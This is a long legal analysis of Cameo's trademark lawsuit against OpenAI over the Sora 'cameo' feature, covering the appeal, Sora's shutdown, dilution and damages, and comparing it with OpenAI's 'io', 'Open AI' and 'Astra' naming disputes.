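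Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. A California statute lets living people sue a business that knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. Another extends similar protection for 70 years after death.

A feature can respect one of the two kinds of rights and violate the other. If Jake Paul fully consents to his Sora likeness and OpenAI calls it a "cameo", OpenAI has broken the November order even though nobody has violated his right of publicity. If OpenAI instead lets users generate an actor who never agreed to it, in a feature called "Characters", it has complied with the order but might face a claim from the actor.

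The law does connect them in one situation. The Lanham Act lets celebrities sue when an advertiser falsely suggests that they endorse a product. The singer Tom Waits won a case in 1992 against the snack company Frito-Lay over a radio advertisement that imitated his voice. His voice worked somewhat like a trademark, because listeners might have thought he approved of the product. But the right to object belonged to Waits, just as the right to object to a misleading Sora video of Paul would belong mainly to Paul.

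OpenAI handled the use of people's likenesses separately from its use of the name "Cameo", as the case of Martin Luther King Jr. shows. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported that OpenAI blocked videos of King after his estate complained. OpenAI said at the time that public figures or their families should have the final say over their likenesses. Less than a week later, it told Cameo that it would keep the name.

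King's family also had some legal support. In 1982 Georgia's highest court ruled, in a dispute over plastic busts of King, that the right of publicity survives a person's death. But no court ordered OpenAI to stop the Sora videos of King. OpenAI stopped them under its own policy, which it could later change, but it needed a judge's permission or the end of the lawsuit to bring back the name "cameo".

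## What happened to the appeal and the lawsuit after Sora closed?

OpenAI could also have regained the name by winning an appeal, which it pursued for five weeks in the spring of 2026. On 11 March, a few days before the usual 30-day deadline, it filed notice that it would ask the Ninth Circuit to reverse the order, Bloomberg Law reported.

### What the appeals court would have reviewed

The Ninth Circuit would have used the evidence Judge Lee had in February to review whether she had made a serious mistake in granting the preliminary injunction. It would not have decided whether OpenAI had infringed Cameo's trademark.

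Appeals judges check some parts of a ruling more strictly than others. They decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge. They accept her findings of fact, even ones they would not have made themselves, unless they are firmly convinced she was wrong. On matters of judgement, such as how to weigh one company's hardship against the other's, they overturn her decision only if it was unreasonable or rested on a legal error.

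This would have made the appeal difficult, because the Ninth Circuit treats two of the central questions, whether confusion is likely and whether a name is suggestive or descriptive, as mostly factual. OpenAI would have had a better chance arguing that Judge Lee made a legal error. For instance, it could have argued that she applied the wrong test for fair use, because a word can describe a feature without covering everything the feature does. That criticism fits her November opinion, but its strength on appeal would have depended on how she explained the point in February.

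The appeal also carried a risk for OpenAI. Judge Lee's order does not bind any other judge, but a published Ninth Circuit opinion would bind the federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

### How Sora closed

On 24 March, 13 days after filing the notice, OpenAI announced on social media that it was "saying goodbye" to Sora, AP (2026) reported. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* that OpenAI would end both the consumer app and the API, which lets other companies' software use the Sora model. Its Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world to help robots with practical tasks.

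The spokesperson mentioned growing demand for computing power. Sora used a lot of it when all the leading AI companies were short, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and OpenAI wanted to focus on business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. The closure also ended a deal in which Disney had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The dispute over the name probably had little to do with the decision, since OpenAI had already renamed the feature and could have kept running it.

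OpenAI announced in March that it would shut down Sora. It planned to close the app and website on 26 April and the API on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. It would then permanently delete users' data, possibly after giving them a last chance to download it.

That deletion could affect the lawsuit, because records of how people used the feature would help to show, for example, what share of the videos featured celebrities. A company in a lawsuit has to preserve evidence that may be relevant, even if it has told users it will delete their data, and a court can penalise it if the evidence is lost.

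### What dropping the appeal did

On Thursday 16 April, OpenAI asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss its appeal. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI gave the closure of Sora in March as its reason, but the app still had ten days left to run if OpenAI kept to its published schedule. Weld (2026), in *OpenAI Drops 9th Circ. Appeal Over 'Cameo' TM Block*, also reported that OpenAI had dropped the appeal. Appeals courts nearly always grant a party's request to dismiss its own appeal.

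The February order therefore stayed in force, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule on Judge Lee's reasoning.

OpenAI might instead have asked the Ninth Circuit to declare the dispute over the order moot, meaning that events had left nothing to decide, and to erase the order. Appeals courts often do this so that the losing side isn't bound by a ruling it never had the chance to challenge. But the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994) that a party whose own choices made a case moot normally cannot have the ruling erased. The request would probably have failed because OpenAI chose to close Sora.

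OpenAI can no longer file a new appeal against the February order itself. It can ask Judge Lee to lift the order because circumstances have changed, and appeal if she refuses. It can also appeal after a final judgment. It has little reason to hurry, because it no longer has a Sora app in which to use the name.

### Why a lawsuit can outlive the product

Courts decide separately what a company may do in future and what it owes for the past. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981). A deaf graduate student had won a preliminary injunction requiring his university to pay for a sign-language interpreter. He graduated before the appeals were over, so it no longer mattered whether the injunction had been right. But the two sides still disagreed about who should ultimately pay for the interpreter, and the Court sent that question back for a trial.

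Similarly, closing Sora did not undo any harm to Cameo from the weeks when OpenAI used the name. Cameo can still ask for money even if a judge decides that it no longer needs an injunction.

*Camenisch* also helps OpenAI. The Supreme Court said that findings made for a preliminary injunction do not bind the court at trial, because the parties have to prepare for those hearings in a hurry. So by dropping the appeal, OpenAI did not concede that "cameo" was suggestive or that anyone was likely to be confused.

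Cameo may also still want a permanent injunction. Courts are wary when a defendant stops after being sued and argues that the case is over, because the defendant could start again once the case is dismissed. A defendant who stops voluntarily must generally make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct is not reasonably likely to recur.

In 1986, the Ninth Circuit disagreed with a trial judge who saw no need for an injunction against a clothing retailer that had stopped selling shirts with a counterfeit Polo emblem. It reasoned that an injunction would do the retailer little harm if it really meant to obey the law, and would protect the trademark owner if it did not. On 23 April 2026, a week after OpenAI dropped the Cameo appeal, a judge in Northern California similarly barred OpenAI from using "io" for AI devices, even though the company had announced in February that it was giving up the name,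 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

Some promises are enough to end a case, as in *Already v. Nike* (2013). Nike sued Already, a smaller shoe company, over the design of its trainers, and Already countersued to cancel Nike's trademark. Nike then promised, unconditionally and irrevocably, never to sue over Already's existing designs or close imitations of them. The Supreme Court held that this ended the dispute, because Already had no plans for a shoe that the promise didn't cover.

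OpenAI could do something similar by promising never to use "cameo" as the name of a video feature, but there is no public sign that it has. Closing Sora is weaker than such a promise, though far more expensive, because OpenAI could release another video product and has never accepted that Cameo has a right to stop it using the word.

### Dilution: harm without confusion

Lawyers often explain blurring, one of the two harms in Cameo's dilution claims, with the imaginary example of Kodak pianos. Few buyers would think a camera company had made the pianos, but "Kodak" would no longer bring only cameras to mind, and enough such products would weaken the name.

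Even if a jury decided that people knew Sora was separate from Cameo, and so rejected the infringement claim, Cameo could in principle still win on dilution. Jack Daniel's did so in 2025 in a case about "Bad Spaniels", a dog toy shaped like its bottle and covered in jokes about dog excrement. A federal judge in Arizona found that buyers were unlikely to be confused, so Jack Daniel's lost on infringement, but it won on dilution because the toy tarnished the whiskey's name.

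Cameo says in its complaint that OpenAI's use was blurring its name by "whittling away" the name's distinctiveness. It says the use would also tarnish the name because people would come to associate "Cameo" with OpenAI, with OpenAI's "questionable business practices" and with "AI slop", a common insult for low-quality material mass-produced with AI.

The slop argument is plausible but fits poorly with the rest of the complaint. Cameo calls Sora's videos "extremely realistic" to show that customers could choose Sora over its own service. OpenAI could ask how videos good enough to pass for Cameo's can also be bad enough to disgrace it. Cameo's best answer is that slop is a matter of effort as well as picture quality, so even a perfect imitation of a birthday greeting is slop if the celebrity never knew about the birthday.

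The part about business practices is weaker. Under the Lanham Act, the harm has to come from the association people make between two similar names. Someone who dislikes how OpenAI treats copyright owners might well avoid OpenAI, but seems much less likely to lower their opinion of Cameo, which sells greetings from actors.

The blurring claim has a different problem, which is that "cameo" is an ordinary word. Courts consider how distinctive the famous name is and whether its owner is nearly the only one using it. Others, including film critics, also use the word "cameo". According to Judge Lee's order, OpenAI also told the Northern District of California in November that classic fair use protected it against dilution as well as infringement. If that defence succeeded at trial, Cameo could lose both kinds of claim.

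### Is Cameo famous enough?

In a motion reported on 6 January 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Lee to dismiss the dilution claims, arguing that Cameo had not shown its name was famous enough (Weld, 2026, *OpenAI Says Cameo Lacks Name Recognition For TM Claim*).

A name is famous under the Lanham Act only if it is "widely recognized by the general consuming public of the United States" as identifying one business's goods or services. Courts consider how long and how widely the owner has advertised, how much it has sold and where, how many people recognise the name, and whether the owner has registered it. The name must also have become famous before the other side first used it, so any recognition Cameo has gained from suing OpenAI does not count.

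Congress adopted this definition in 2006, partly to stop owners from relying on fame within a single trade or hobby. Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Nike are the usual examples of names that meet it. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that even Coach, the handbag company, had not proved that its name was famous enough.

*The Cameo Battle*, an article by the law firm Lerner David, gives the fullest public account of OpenAI's argument, although it wrongly says OpenAI was only planning the Sora feature. OpenAI said that Cameo was a young company with about ten million sales, millions of followers and mentions on three television shows. It also complained that Cameo had not identified any advertising campaigns, disclosed its marketing budget, said where in the country it made its sales, or shown that it had lost money.

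Most of these criticisms have some merit. Even if a different American had bought each of the ten million videos sold over eight years, the buyers would be only about 3 per cent of the country's roughly 340 million people, and Cameo's figure covers customers worldwide. But far more people watch these videos than buy them. Cameo's complaint also names *Saturday Night Live*, *The Tonight Show*, *The Daily Show* and *The Simpsons*. A joke about Cameo on *The Simpsons* is decent evidence of fame, since viewers have to know the name to get the joke.

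The complaint about lost money is the weakest because, under the 2006 law, the owner of a famous mark can get an injunction against dilution without proving actual economic injury.

OpenAI compared Cameo to Pinterest, the image-sharing site, which failed to prove fame despite having 25 million monthly users. But Pinterest lost in 2015 after a trial, where it had to prove its fame with evidence. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they plausibly support a legal claim. At that stage, Cameo has to do more than state that it is famous, but it does not have to produce its marketing accounts.

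A ruling from New York is a closer comparison. The publisher Ziff Davis had sued OpenAI mainly over copyright, but also for trademark dilution. The court's *Opinion and Order* (2025), dated 15 December, dismissed part of the dilution claim. The court let the claim proceed for the news site Mashable, partly because Mashable had millions of monthly users, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). But it found that Ziff Davis had not alleged enough about its other brands, including CNET, PCMag and IGN.

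If millions of monthly users are enough to show fame at this stage, Cameo's followers, press coverage and 100 million annual views probably are too. But the New York decision does not bind Judge Lee, who could reasonably follow the stricter cases. Her November finding that the name was commercially strong does not establish fame, which is a much higher standard. Cameo would probably need a national survey at trial and could easily lose.

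The hearing on the motion was due on 29 April 2026, according to Secure Your Trademark, but that date may be wrong because the same post misdates Cameo's first letter. There is no known ruling. Law360's list of its reports on the case included none by 19 June, but the list also omits the appeal, which Law360 covered, so it could be missing a ruling too.

A win for OpenAI would have narrowed the case without ending it, because the motion did not challenge the infringement claims, on which the February order is based. Judges also usually let a plaintiff add facts and try again the first time they dismiss a claim for lack of detail. Cameo's California dilution claim might be slightly easier to save, because state law depends on recognition among Californians, and a company that sells videos by actors and musicians may be better known there.

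### How much money is at stake?

Under the Lanham Act, a trademark owner who proves infringement can recover its own losses, the infringer's profits and the costs of the lawsuit, "subject to the principles of equity". Judges therefore have a lot of room to decide what is fair.

Cameo's own losses would be hard to prove. It would have to separate customers who left because of the shared name from those who preferred free AI videos. Cameo might instead claim the price of a licence for the name or, as in the Big O case, the cost of corrective advertising. A judge can award up to three times the trademark owner's proven losses, but only as compensation.

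To recover OpenAI's profits, Cameo would have to prove only OpenAI's revenue from sales connected with the infringement. OpenAI would then have to prove any costs to be deducted. If, to use invented figures, Sora brought in $2 million while the feature was called "cameo" and OpenAI spent $5 million on computing power to run it, there would be no profit to award. Sora probably did lose money, because it was largely free to use and expensive to run. OpenAI could also argue that people came for the technology and would have come whatever the feature was called. A judge who found the resulting amount too low could award a different sum that seemed just.

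Any award of profits could also depend on which OpenAI company received Sora's income. In *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025), the Supreme Court threw out an award of about $43 million because the trial judge had counted the profits of affiliated companies that the trademark owner had not sued. If Sora's income went to an OpenAI company other than the five that Cameo sued, Cameo might have to add that company to the case.

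OpenAI's state of mind affects the amount. Some federal courts awarded profits only against wilful infringers until the Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020). Factories in China had put counterfeits of Romag's magnetic snaps into handbags they made for Fossil. A jury found that Fossil had shown "callous disregard" for Romag's rights but had not acted wilfully. The Court held that Romag could still seek Fossil's profits, though it called a defendant's mental state "a highly important consideration".

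Cameo therefore does not have to prove that OpenAI chose the name to exploit its reputation, but it would probably get more if it did. Its best evidence comes from after the launch, when OpenAI kept using the name for the 42 days between Cameo's letter and the November order. OpenAI can reply that refusing a demand in a lawyer's letter is not bad faith if the refusal has a reasonable legal basis.

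Intent matters even more for some of Cameo's other requests. Cameo can recover money for federal dilution only if OpenAI acted wilfully. Exemplary damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than plaintiffs normally have to meet. The claim under California's Business and Professions Code would add little, because that law lets a private company recover money the defendant took from it, but not damages.

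Even with a jury, a judge would probably set any award of profits. In a 2015 case about Bob Marley merchandise, the Ninth Circuit held that the Constitution does not guarantee a jury for that calculation. Each side normally pays its own lawyers in American courts, but a judge can order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees in an "exceptional" trademark case.

The likely sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size. They could easily be less than the cost of a trial, unless Cameo found evidence of deliberate copying or serious lasting harm to its business.

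### Where the case stands

The last confirmed step is OpenAI's motion of 16 April 2026 to drop the appeal. By early December there was no public report of a settlement, a dismissal, a ruling on dilution or a trial date.

A settlement would make sense for both companies. OpenAI no longer has a Sora app that needs the name, and Cameo has already achieved its main aim without a trial. Cameo would presumably want OpenAI to promise never to use the name, and perhaps to pay some of its legal costs. Such agreements are often confidential, so the only public record might be a one-page notice dismissing the case.

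If the lawsuit has already ended in a settlement, the February order ended with it, and any remaining restriction on OpenAI comes from the settlement. If the case is still open, the order still applies, and the companies would normally exchange documents and question witnesses before either asked for a judgment without a trial. During that exchange, Cameo would see for the first time OpenAI's internal messages about how it chose the name.

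## How do OpenAI's other trademark disputes compare?

OpenAI has fought at least three other disputes over names in the same federal court since 2023. IYO, a maker of ear-worn devices, and TradeSun, a software company, accused OpenAI of taking their names, as Cameo did. In the third dispute, over the name "Open AI", OpenAI owned the trademark and sued a much smaller company.

| Disputed name | Who used it first? | How alike were the names and products? | What did the court order? | OpenAI's main argument |
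|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cameo" | Cameo | Same word; both offered personalised celebrity videos | Ban during the lawsuit | The word describes the feature |
| "io" | IYO | Same sound, one letter apart; both companies were developing AI devices | Ban during the lawsuit, which later settled | No product was on sale; later, that it had dropped the name |
| "Open AI" | Disputed | Identical except for a space; both offered a chatbot and an image generator | Permanent ban on OpenAI's opponent | The public linked the name to OpenAI |
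| "Astra" | TradeSun, by its own account | Same word; both sell AI software to banks, according to TradeSun | No known order | The complaint has no basis |

### A ban on a name OpenAI had given up

On 21 May 2025 OpenAI announced its merger with io Products, a hardware start-up led by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. IYO, which had a federal trademark registration for its name, sued on 9 June. It had developed the IYO ONE, a $999 "audio computer" that people wear in their ears and talk to.

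Sam Altman called IYO's lawsuit "silly" and described its chief executive, Jason Rugolo, as having persistently asked OpenAI to invest (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman fires back at ‘silly’ lawsuit*). That may cast doubt on Rugolo's motives, but it also makes it hard for OpenAI to say it had never heard of IYO.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fires Back at IYO’s Bid to Block Use of Io* (2025) reported that OpenAI argued in court that any confusion was "purely hypothetical" because nobody could yet buy an "io" device. Judge Trina Thompson still granted a temporary restraining order on 20 June, and OpenAI appealed.

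The appeal failed on 3 December. In the Ninth Circuit's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025), three judges explained that a company can infringe a trademark by advertising a product before selling it. OpenAI had made its announcement video to build anticipation for the first "io" device. It also had a working prototype and planned to release a product in 2026, so the judges thought the threat was close enough for a court to act. OpenAI could not have argued that the threat from "cameo" was too distant, because people were already using the feature when Cameo sued.

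Meanwhile, IYO had accused OpenAI of breaking the TRO. OpenAI had put its merger announcement back on its website, with wording similar to the version it had taken down. At a hearing in September, Judge Thompson questioned whether the post marketed any actual products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Sanctions for Website Post in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025) reported that she refused to impose sanctions because IYO had not shown a violation.

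The appeals judges later cited that refusal as a sign of how narrow the TRO was. The order applied only to marketing or selling products similar enough to IYO's audio computer. The ban on "cameo" is similarly narrow.

### Why the promise was not enough

In February 2026, OpenAI told the court it had decided to drop the name "io". Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, declared that the company would not use "io" or "IYO", in any capitalisation, to name or market AI hardware. OpenAI asked the judge to leave the TRO in place and postpone the next hearing until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026).

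In March, Judge Thompson refused to delay the suit. She found that OpenAI had lacked diligence because it waited more than six months after acquiring io Products to ask for the delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026). At the hearing on 14 April, she called the request "a red flag". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026) reported that January 2027 was only about a month before the date when OpenAI said it might launch its hardware.

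OpenAI's reply was reasonable because the TRO would have stopped it from using the name in the meantime. But IYO would have spent most of another year trying to raise money without knowing whether it could stop others from using its name, and the judge would have had to rule just before a major product launch.

She granted the preliminary injunction on 23 April and gave her reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Welinder's declaration did not make it "absolutely clear" to her that OpenAI would never go back to the name, because he had described a business decision that OpenAI could reverse and had ruled out only two spellings. Mintz's *Judge Questions OpenAI's Position in Ongoing Trademark Dispute* quotes IYO's lawyer, Anthony Viola, arguing that OpenAI had not given up the ability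 to use "a different variation of IYO".

IYO had also found eight trademark applications for computer hardware from a company called Weynorth Limited. The names closely resembled both IYO's trademark and the one in OpenAI's announcement. When IYO asked for documents about Weynorth, OpenAI objected without saying whether it was connected to the company. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI told the judge that Weynorth had abandoned the applications four days earlier. She declined to consider this because OpenAI had raised it too late.

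Judge Thompson did not find that OpenAI controlled Weynorth. OpenAI could have learned about the abandonment from the trademark office's public records. But OpenAI had to remove doubt about its plans, and a direct answer about Weynorth would have helped.

Her reasoning about the promise is more convincing than parts of her analysis of confusion. She used her doubts about OpenAI's future plans to support findings on the trademark's strength, the names' similarity and OpenAI's intent. Whether OpenAI might go back to "io" does not affect how much the two names sound alike. Relying on those doubts probably did not change the result, because the Ninth Circuit had already accepted most of the same findings in December.

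Unlike Cameo in November, IYO also had a consumer survey, in which 62.3 per cent of respondents were confused, or 24 per cent after subtracting the control group's results. OpenAI objected that the survey left out its name and logo, and that more than a third of respondents had household incomes below $50,000 and so were unlikely to buy a $1,000 device. The objection about the name is weaker than the one about income because IYO was alleging reverse confusion, and people who knew that "io" belonged to OpenAI might have been even more likely to think that IYO did too. OpenAI did not produce its own survey, and the judge gave IYO's a little weight without deciding how accurate it was.

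Judge Thompson did not require a bond, because OpenAI had not asked for one.

In July 2026, the two companies agreed in principle to settle while OpenAI was asking Judge Thompson to change or lift the injunction, according to 9to5Mac's *iyO's trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026). The terms are not public.

### When OpenAI owned the ordinary words

Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who wanted to build tools for people working on AI, bought the web address open.ai in March 2015. He applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark on 11 December, around the day OpenAI announced its founding. The trademark office decided the name merely described his services, and it ended up on the Supplemental Register, a secondary list for names that are not yet distinctive. OpenAI could not register its own name either, partly because it was descriptive and partly because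 Ravine opposed the application.

OpenAI sued Ravine and his company in August 2023, after he had launched an image generator and a chatbot under the "Open AI" name. OpenAI's lawyers included Margret Caruso, who later defended its use of "cameo" before Judge Lee. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers issued a preliminary injunction against Ravine in February 2024. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges upheld it that November in *OpenAI, Inc. v. Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc.*

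Because OpenAI's name was descriptive, the dispute depended on whether the public had linked it to the company before Ravine started competing, which the courts placed in November 2022. The majority accepted that the public had probably done so by September, when more than 1.5 million people were using OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, to make over two million images a day.

Judge Collins dissented because he thought Judge Gonzalez Rogers had not clearly applied this rule. She had first written that OpenAI's name was "at least suggestive". After Ravine pointed out that she had misdated a trademark office decision, she replaced this with a finding that the name "had acquired secondary meaning". She had also relied on ChatGPT as evidence, though OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, two weeks after the date she had accepted for Ravine's first infringing use. Collins added that a product can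 be popular without people recognising its maker's name. He said that she should reconsider, but did not say that OpenAI should lose.

OpenAI won the case without a trial on 21 July 2025, a date given by The Fashion Law. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* that no reasonable jury could doubt that the public linked the name to OpenAI by November 2022. She again cited ChatGPT, this time dating its release to 15 November, so she did not fully answer Collins's objection. But she had plenty of other evidence, including nearly seven years of use and three million DALL·E users.

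The judge did not decide whether Ravine had used the name first. Even if he had, that would not have been enough, because his early tools were discussion platforms that hardly anyone used. One had at most 37 users in the United States. She compared him to a company that ran a list-making website called "ipad.mobi" before Apple released the iPad. That company could not later use the name for a very different service, because by then the public connected the name with Apple.

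The judge also cancelled Ravine's registration for fraud. Ravine had given the trademark office a picture of a tool that did not exist when he applied, with comments posted by his own employee. She permanently barred him from using "Open AI" for any AI product or service.

OpenAI then asked for more than $9.8 million in legal fees and costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks $9.8 Million in Legal Fees After Trademark Victory* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Owner of ‘open.ai’ Domain Appeals Trademark Suit Loss to OpenAI* (2025) reported that Ravine appealed on 29 August. It is unclear how the fee request or the appeal ended.

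### Does this fit OpenAI's argument about "cameo"?

Cameo can point out that OpenAI won a ban on someone else's use of "Open AI" and, three months later, told the press that nobody could claim exclusive ownership of "cameo". Unlike OpenAI, Cameo also had a trademark registration granted without proof of public recognition.

OpenAI's position on delay is harder to defend. It told Judge Lee that Cameo's one-month wait showed there was no emergency, but it had earlier taken about nine months to sue Ravine, even counting from November 2022. Ravine argued that OpenAI had waited eight years. The Ninth Circuit excused the wait because a trademark owner does not have to sue until the other company becomes a direct competitor.

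OpenAI also criticised Cameo for not identifying any advertising campaigns. In its own case, OpenAI had relied on "extensive unsolicited media coverage and millions of users", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks Ruling Invalidating Unrelated ‘Open AI’ Trademark* (2025). Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed that a company in a new industry did not need traditional advertising. But OpenAI had to prove only that its customers recognised its name, while Cameo's dilution claims require fame among the general public.

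OpenAI's best answer is that it never claimed to own every use of the words "open" and "AI". It accepted that its name was descriptive and proved that people recognised it. Ravine used "Open AI" as the name of a company and its products, whereas OpenAI says it used "cameo" only to describe what a feature did. A company can enforce its own brand and also claim the right to use another's brand name in its ordinary meaning without contradicting itself.

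The Ravine ruling helps OpenAI on the dictionary question. Ravine's linguistics expert argued that "open" had too many meanings to be descriptive. Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that only one meaning had to describe the product. By the same logic, "cameo" could describe Sora's feature even if only one of its meanings fits. Judge Lee would not have to follow this reasoning, because the Ravine ruling addressed whether a trademark was descriptive, not whether someone had made fair use of it.

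OpenAI's legal arguments about the two names are therefore compatible, although its statement to the press was too broad. Its complaint about Cameo's delay still looks opportunistic.

### The lawsuit over "Astra"

TradeSun sued OpenAI on 5 October 2026, about a month after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. TradeSun has sold software under the name "Astra" since 2021 and registered the name in 2022 for services that include AI software, as 杨 reported in *OpenAI遭商标侵权诉讼，"Astra"名称引发法律纠纷*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's coverage.

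TradeSun alleges reverse confusion. It fears that customers will think its software belongs to OpenAI or runs on OpenAI's model, or that TradeSun copied the name. It says both companies offer banks and other businesses tools that read commercial documents, extract and check data, and screen for risk. TradeSun wants OpenAI to remove "Astra" from all its products and hand over the profits it made from the name. An OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint had no basis.

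A fair use defence would be difficult for OpenAI, more so than with "cameo", because "Astra" is Latin for "stars" and does not describe a language model. OpenAI could argue instead that many businesses use the name, including Google, which introduced an AI assistant project called Astra in 2024. It could also argue that banks choose software carefully and would know whom they were buying it from. That argument would be much stronger here than for a free video app.

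OpenAI also uses the name for more than the model. *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), which OpenAI published less than three weeks before TradeSun sued, announced a version for law firms and legal technology companies. A similar product for banks would bring OpenAI closer to TradeSun's business, and each new product would make the name more expensive to change.

The complaint is the latest known step in the case. 杨 also reported in October that the "cameo" lawsuit was still pending.

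### How does OpenAI pick names?

IYO, Cameo and TradeSun all had federal registrations before OpenAI publicly used the disputed names. OpenAI could have found "cameo" and "Astra" with a simple search of the trademark office's records, and it knew IYO from meetings. It kept using "cameo" after Cameo objected and, according to IYO, kept using "io" until IYO sued. The cases suggest only that OpenAI is sometimes willing to launch under a name that a smaller company has registered for something similar, and to go to court before changing it.

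These disputes do not show that OpenAI fails to check names or copies them deliberately. Its lawyers may have found each registration and decided that the risk was acceptable. Ive's start-up was already called "io" when OpenAI acquired it, so that case is better evidence of how OpenAI responds to objections than of how it chooses names. No court has ruled after a trial that OpenAI infringed any of the three trademarks.

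Three accusations in 16 months don't necessarily show that OpenAI is unusually careless, because it releases many products and attracts far more attention than most companies. Judging that would require knowing how many names it considered and how often comparable companies end up in similar disputes. Names that its lawyers rejected before launch, and disputes that it settled after a private letter, would not appear in court records. OpenAI's internal trademark searches would be better evidence than another lawsuit.
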